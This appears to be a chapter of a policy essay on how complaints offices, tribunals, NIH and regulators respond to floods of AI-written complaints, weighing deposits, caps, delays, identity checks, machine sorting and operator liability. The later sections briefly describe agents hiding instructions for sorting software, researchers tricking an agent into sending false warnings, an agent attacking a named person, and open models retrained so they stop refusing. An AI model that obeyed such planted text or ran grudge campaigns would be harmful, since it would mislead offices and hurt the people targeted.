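Replacing fifty hours of work with a £250 fee would deter people with empty bank accounts instead of people with full-time jobs. A plain fee is also the same whether or not a claim is good. Suppose a worker is owed £500 and claiming it costs £390. Claiming is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 78%. If the worker gets the £390 back after a win, a 44% chance is enough. In general, if the claim is worth V, the charge is F and the chance of winning is p, claiming is worthwhile when pV > F with a plain fee, and when pV > (1 − p)F with a refundable deposit.

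Britain charged fees in its employment tribunals from July 2013. Taking a simple claim to a hearing cost £390, and a complex one, such as unfair dismissal, cost £1,200. The government had assumed that each £100 in fees would reduce claims by 1 to 5%, so the £390 fee should have prevented at most a fifth of simple claims. According to the UK Supreme Court judgment that struck the fees down, *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), claims fell by 66 to 70% and stayed down. The improving economy could explain a fall of only about 8%.

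The fees didn't weed out weak claims. The Law Gazette reports that in 2012/13, 11% of claims succeeded at a hearing and 7% failed. In late 2015, 6% succeeded and 6% failed. Small claims fell the most. According to a trade union report cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay fell by 85%. Such claims are often easy to prove, so the fees may have kept out some of the strongest cases.

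A tribunal would normally order a losing employer to repay these fees. But the worker had to collect the money from the employer, and an official study found that 35% of winners received nothing from their awards even after taking enforcement action.

Fee waivers were supposed to protect the poor. The government expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial waiver, but by 2016 only about 29% did. A couple with £3,000 in savings didn't qualify, even if the money was a redundancy payment. Applying also takes effort. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study administrative burden, divide the difficulty of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A means-tested waiver can add all three to those of the claim itself. An AI agent could fill in the waiver form, but it can't help a worker whose savings are over the limit.

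Workers have been able to claim for free again since 2017. Individual claims rose by 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June 2026, according to *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Guardian article on AI-written complaints. That is close to the average of about 13,500 a quarter in the year before the fees, when workers made 53,844 individual claims (Legal Action Group, *Workers priced out of justice*, 2017).

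A deposit worked better at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. Consumers can complain for free, but many used claims companies, which sent in cases in bulk for a share of the payout. In April 2025 the service began charging these companies £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, and crediting back £175 if the complaint succeeded. The service's *Charging professional representatives* compares the years before and after the change, leaving out complaints about motor finance commission.

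| | Representatives, 2024/25 | Representatives, 2025/26 | Direct, 2024/25 | Direct, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 85,230 | 7,117 | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Upheld (2025/26: first nine months) | 25% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| Abandoned, among closed cases | 19% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Direct complaints did not improve over the same period, which suggests that the charge caused the improvement in represented cases. The 37% may change, because 38% of the represented cases from 2025/26 were still open when the service counted them.

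The Financial Ombudsman Service is too generous in concluding that access to justice did not suffer. Representatives brought 78,000 fewer cases, and only about 27,000 of those were the sort they would have abandoned or withdrawn. If a quarter of the other 51,000 would have succeeded, the same share as before, then representatives failed to bring nearly 13,000 good complaints. Some of those people probably complained directly, since direct cases rose by almost 22,000. But representatives told the service that they now often dropped low-value cases. The service reports that they brought 1,800 cases between April and June 2026, 3% of the total.

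The charge had two advantages over the tribunal fees. The service itself returned the money, and the people paying were professionals who could judge their odds. Only 43 firms paid anything in the first year. Charging bulk senders and sparing individuals seems the best version of a deposit, but it depends on having a middleman to charge, and someone who files through a personal agent looks like any other individual.

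### Waiting periods

An office could hold a complaint about a named person for three days and then ask the sender to confirm it. This would cost the sender no money, and someone who wrote in a rage could drop the complaint by doing nothing. The sender would have to confirm it personally, since an agent with a standing instruction would confirm it automatically.

There is little field evidence on how many people would drop a complaint if they had to wait, and laboratory results on cooling off disagree. Britain has something close to a waiting period, because since 2014 most workers have had to contact the conciliation service Acas before making a tribunal claim. The share of employment disputes that reached Acas or a tribunal but never became a claim rose from 22% in 2012/13 to 80% in 2015/16. But Britain introduced tribunal fees at nearly the same time, so these figures can't show how many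 people calmed down and how many couldn't pay.

Delay hurts people with urgent problems, such as a tenant about to lose a home. It can also use up the time allowed for legal action. Workers usually have three months to bring a tribunal claim, and the law pauses that limit during conciliation. A complaints office could likewise pause its own deadlines during a waiting period. The waiting period would not stop the sender from publishing an attack on a website in the meantime.

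### Identity checks and personal appearances

An office that verifies names knows who is complaining, but not how much each person cares. Verification is still useful when many complaints arrive together, because the office can distinguish 200 people from one person whose agent sent 200 complaints. Senders can also be held responsible for lies.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity checks into the services most exposed to agentic flooding. More than 100 jurisdictions already have digital identity systems, though their quality varies widely. An office that knows who is applying can fill in the details it already holds, which can reduce work for honest applicants. Older tests of whether a visitor is human, such as CAPTCHA puzzles, no longer work reliably. A phone call is also weaker evidence that the caller is human than it used to be, because software can now produce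 a voice.

An agent can't attend an appointment, so turning up in person still shows that somebody spent an afternoon on the matter. But an afternoon is easier to spare for people with free time and a car than for carers, shift workers and disabled people, who may have the most to complain about. Identity checks are dangerous for people who fear the person or body they are complaining about.

In September 2025, Australia's government introduced a bill to ban anonymous freedom of information requests and charge fees for requests. It complained that staff had spent over a million hours on requests in 2024, partly because technology made it easy to produce vague or vexatious ones, according to The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*. But officials admitted that they couldn't identify requests from AI bots, or say whether there were any, according to Region (2025).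 Opposition parties and transparency groups objected, and the government dropped the bill on 5 March 2026, as InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports. A million hours is a real burden, but the government never showed how much of it came from machines or anonymous people, so nobody could tell whether the ban would have reduced it.

### Limits per person

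A cap limits even people whom no price or delay deters. NIH (2025), the US agency that funds medical research, found evidence that AI tools had let lead researchers submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round. It limited each lead researcher to six applications a year from September 2025.

A year later, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported a record of over 35,000 applications for the January 2027 round, even before the small business deadlines. The previous record was 33,640. Reviewers will discuss only 30 to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. The notice gives no cause for the rise. The cap may still have worked as designed. It stops one person from sending 40 applications, but few researchers had ever sent more than six a year, and the total can still rise if many people each send one more.

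American courts face the same difficulty with their many first-time plaintiffs. A cap also needs an identity check, or senders will use other people's names. A cap wrongly shuts out people who have many real problems at once, such as a disabled person who depends on several failing services. An office can reduce this harm by letting people choose which of their complaints it handles first, or by exempting emergencies.

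### Word limits, fixed forms and disclosure rules

By 2026 many institutions were improvising. Governments had responded to just over half of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Japanese authorities blocked some comments on energy policy by IP address. A Dutch reform stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations.

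British councils were struggling mainly with length. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that was "only growing". Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints used to average about two pages and that most were now ten times longer. The longest she knew of was about 200 pages. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that some institutions have set word limits or required fixed templates. Wiltshire Council was considering using AI to summarize long emails and draft first replies.

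A word limit looks like the least harmful of these measures. Cutting 20 pages to two used to be hard work, but an agent can now do it in seconds. Someone with a complicated history of failed care may need more room, but staff can ask for the rest when they want it. Fixed forms go further, with set questions about what happened, when, and what the person wants done. They help people who don't know which details matter, but frustrate people whose problem doesn't fit any of the boxes.

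Rules about AI use itself are harder to defend. The NIH refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed", and lead researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, must certify that AI did not substantially develop theirs, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that a growing number of American courts have issued orders warning people without lawyers that using generative AI could lead to fines or dismissal. The law firm advises its business clients to "capitalize on" such rules. So a rule meant to protect judges also gives companies a new way to get a poor plaintiff's case dismissed. Requiring people to disclose AI use is milder than punishing it, but only honest people comply. Judges need to know whether the cited cases exist, and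 they can check by requiring a copy of each.

### Machines reading what machines write

Organizations that receive complaints written by software can use software to help read them. The time this saves depends on how much of the work is reading. Suppose a 20-page letter takes 40 minutes to read and the problem in it takes three hours to investigate. A machine summary that takes five minutes to read reduces the total from 220 minutes to 185, or by 16%. A 19% rise in the number of letters would cancel the saving.

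Software saves much more effort where it can check the facts. A council's records may show whether a driver had a valid permit on the day of a parking fine, and a program can look that up and propose an answer. But no database records whether a newsletter editor was unfair, so a person has to ask the people involved, and they have to spend time answering.

Automatic replies could even make matters worse, because software can keep writing them indefinitely. If Wiltshire's software drafts a courteous two-page reply and the resident's agent answers every point, both files grow while neither person reads much of either. An office can prevent this by allowing only one reply and one appeal, whether a person or software writes them.

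Senders will also learn what the sorting software looks for. An agent can rewrite a complaint until a similar program rates it urgent, or hide instructions to the software in the text, much as people planted text to stop MJ Rathbun and the Wikipedia agent. Machine reading therefore restores the balance between senders and readers where records can settle the question. Elsewhere, it mostly makes long letters easier to get through, so their writers have less reason to shorten them.

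### A complaints office with 1,000 hours

The figures in this example are illustrative. An office has 1,000 staff hours a month and spends two hours on each complaint, so it can handle 500 a month. AI agents have raised the number of complaints to 1,000 a month. People who complain only once send 700 of these, of which 300 are justified and 400 are baseless. Another 15 people send 20 each, and one in ten of theirs is justified, which brings the total number of justified complaints to 330. The office takes complaints in random order.

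It considers the following measures:

- A £20 deposit, which it returns if the complaint succeeds. This deters 10% of the one-time complainants with just complaints and half of those with baseless ones. The 15 frequent complainants send a third fewer, just and baseless alike.
- A cap of four complaints per person each month.
- Software that sorts complaints. It correctly sets aside 70% of the baseless complaints and wrongly sets aside 10% of the just ones. Staff spend 15 minutes rejecting each of these, without catching the mistakes.

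| Measure | Hours needed | Added to backlog each month | Just complaints lost | Just complaints left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 0 | 165 |
| Deposit | 1,340 | 170 | 40 | 74 |
| Cap | 1,520 | 260 | 24 | 105 |
| Sorting | 1,122 | 61 | 33 | 36 |
| Cap and deposit | 1,020 | 10 | 56 | 5 |
| Cap and sorting | 910 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| All of them | 683 | 0 | 83 | 0 |

If the office does nothing, it nominally loses no complaints, but after a year it would have a backlog of 6,000, a full year's work. No single measure clears the backlog, but a cap combined with sorting does, without charging anyone. Adding the deposit would lose another 28 justified complaints to save hours the office doesn't need, unless it spent those hours rechecking the complaints the software had set aside.

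The ranking depends on the guesses. If agents learned to write baseless complaints that got past the software, so that it caught only 35% of them, sorting alone would leave 266 complaints a month unhandled instead of 61. If most of the surge came from people complaining once, the cap would do almost nothing, as happened at the NIH. The measures also harm different people. The deposit deters poor complainants, the cap shuts out people with several real problems, and the software screens out those who describe a serious wrong badly.

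These measures protect the office better than they protect the person complained about. The history society member sends the charity regulator a single well-written complaint about the editor, which is within the cap and which the software rates as serious. A £20 deposit does not deter someone that angry. It would help the editor if the regulator checked the complaint against the society's own records before asking the editor to respond. That check takes staff time, so an office has good reason to save staff time elsewhere.

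### Requiring friction by law

Offices can set conditions on what they receive, but much of a campaign runs through private email services and social media, whose owners profit from making them easy to use. Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that the law should require some friction on such services. Their examples include a delay before a post appears, a notice that prompts the user to think, and a question that tests whether the user understands what a click will do.

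The main obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and such laws rarely survive. Courts are more lenient towards rules about the time, place and manner of speaking, such as a ban on megaphones at night or a permit requirement for marches. Such a rule must serve an important public interest, restrict speech no more than it needs to and leave people other ways to speak. Frischmann and Benesch argue that much required friction belongs in this category, provided it applies regardless of content.

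That condition is a problem for laws meant to slow down revenge. A law that delayed only hostile messages would depend on their content and face strict scrutiny, while one that delayed every message would also hold up a flood warning or a video of police violence. The First Amendment also protects petitions to the government, which include most complaints to public bodies. Frischmann and Benesch admit that two of the examples they explore are politically unrealistic and would probably fail even the more lenient test.

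Another of their ideas, delaying messages according to how far apart people are in a social network, fits private quarrels better. A first message to a stranger might arrive a day late, while messages between friends went through at once. The member's email to the editor's employer would wait overnight, whatever it said. So would a tenant's first letter to a new landlord about a gas leak, unless the rule exempted emergencies, but angry senders would then claim the exemption too. Friction seems easiest to justify when it limits speed and volume, because such limits burden a person very little and an agent a great deal. Email providers and AI companies can also adopt these limits voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

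### Refusals, identification and liability

AI companies can train their models to refuse hostile work. In the tests of deanonymization and delegated cheating, prohibitions reduced misconduct but did not end it. A grudge campaign is harder to recognize than either, because each step looks like an ordinary request.

The company that runs the agent could see all of a user's complaints, while the committee, the employer and the regulator each see only one. Its agent could stop after the third complaint about the same private person, wait a day and ask the user whether to go on. This would delay even a tenant with legitimate complaints about a landlord, but only by a day. The company would also have to keep track of whom its users complain about, which many people would reasonably dislike.

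Identifying who runs an agent would help after it has done harm. The company that provides the agent could give it a code linked to its operator's account and attach the code to everything the agent sends. A recipient wouldn't learn the operator's name but could report the code to the company, and a court could order the company to reveal the name. Scott Shambaugh could then have had the provider stop the agent that attacked him. A missing code wouldn't prove that a person wrote the message, because an agent that writes from its user's email account looks like the user. Recipients could still process messages with a code faster, as Adam Back proposed for emails that carried a solved puzzle.

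If operators were liable for whatever their agents do, a target wouldn't have to prove that anybody ordered the attack, which Shambaugh couldn't do. But a strict rule would be hard on an operator whose agent had been tricked by a stranger, as researchers tricked the agent Ash into sending false warnings. A fairer rule might require only that operators take reasonable care, for instance by reading attacks on named people before they go out. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably be liable under that rule too.

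Each of these measures is weaker when anybody can download the model. People with modest technical skill can retrain such a model until it stops refusing, and can remove any identifying code. Refusals by the main companies would still matter, because most angry people won't set up an altered model. In the threshold model, if people needed an hour to find and install an altered AI model, fewer than half as many would retaliate as with a willing agent that took six minutes of their time. But they would no longer need that hour once somebody packaged an altered model as an app.

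Liability also deters less when the operators of AI agents are hard to trace. If courts could trace only one operator in 20, the penalty would have to be 20 times the harm to deter as well as compensation that every operator was certain to pay. For £5,000 of harm, the penalty would be £100,000, which few private individuals could pay.

Even an altered model with an unknown operator needs an email account or a website to reach anyone. The companies that provide those can close an account without knowing who runs it. They would first have to decide whether the complaint against it was true, and an agent may have written the complaint too.
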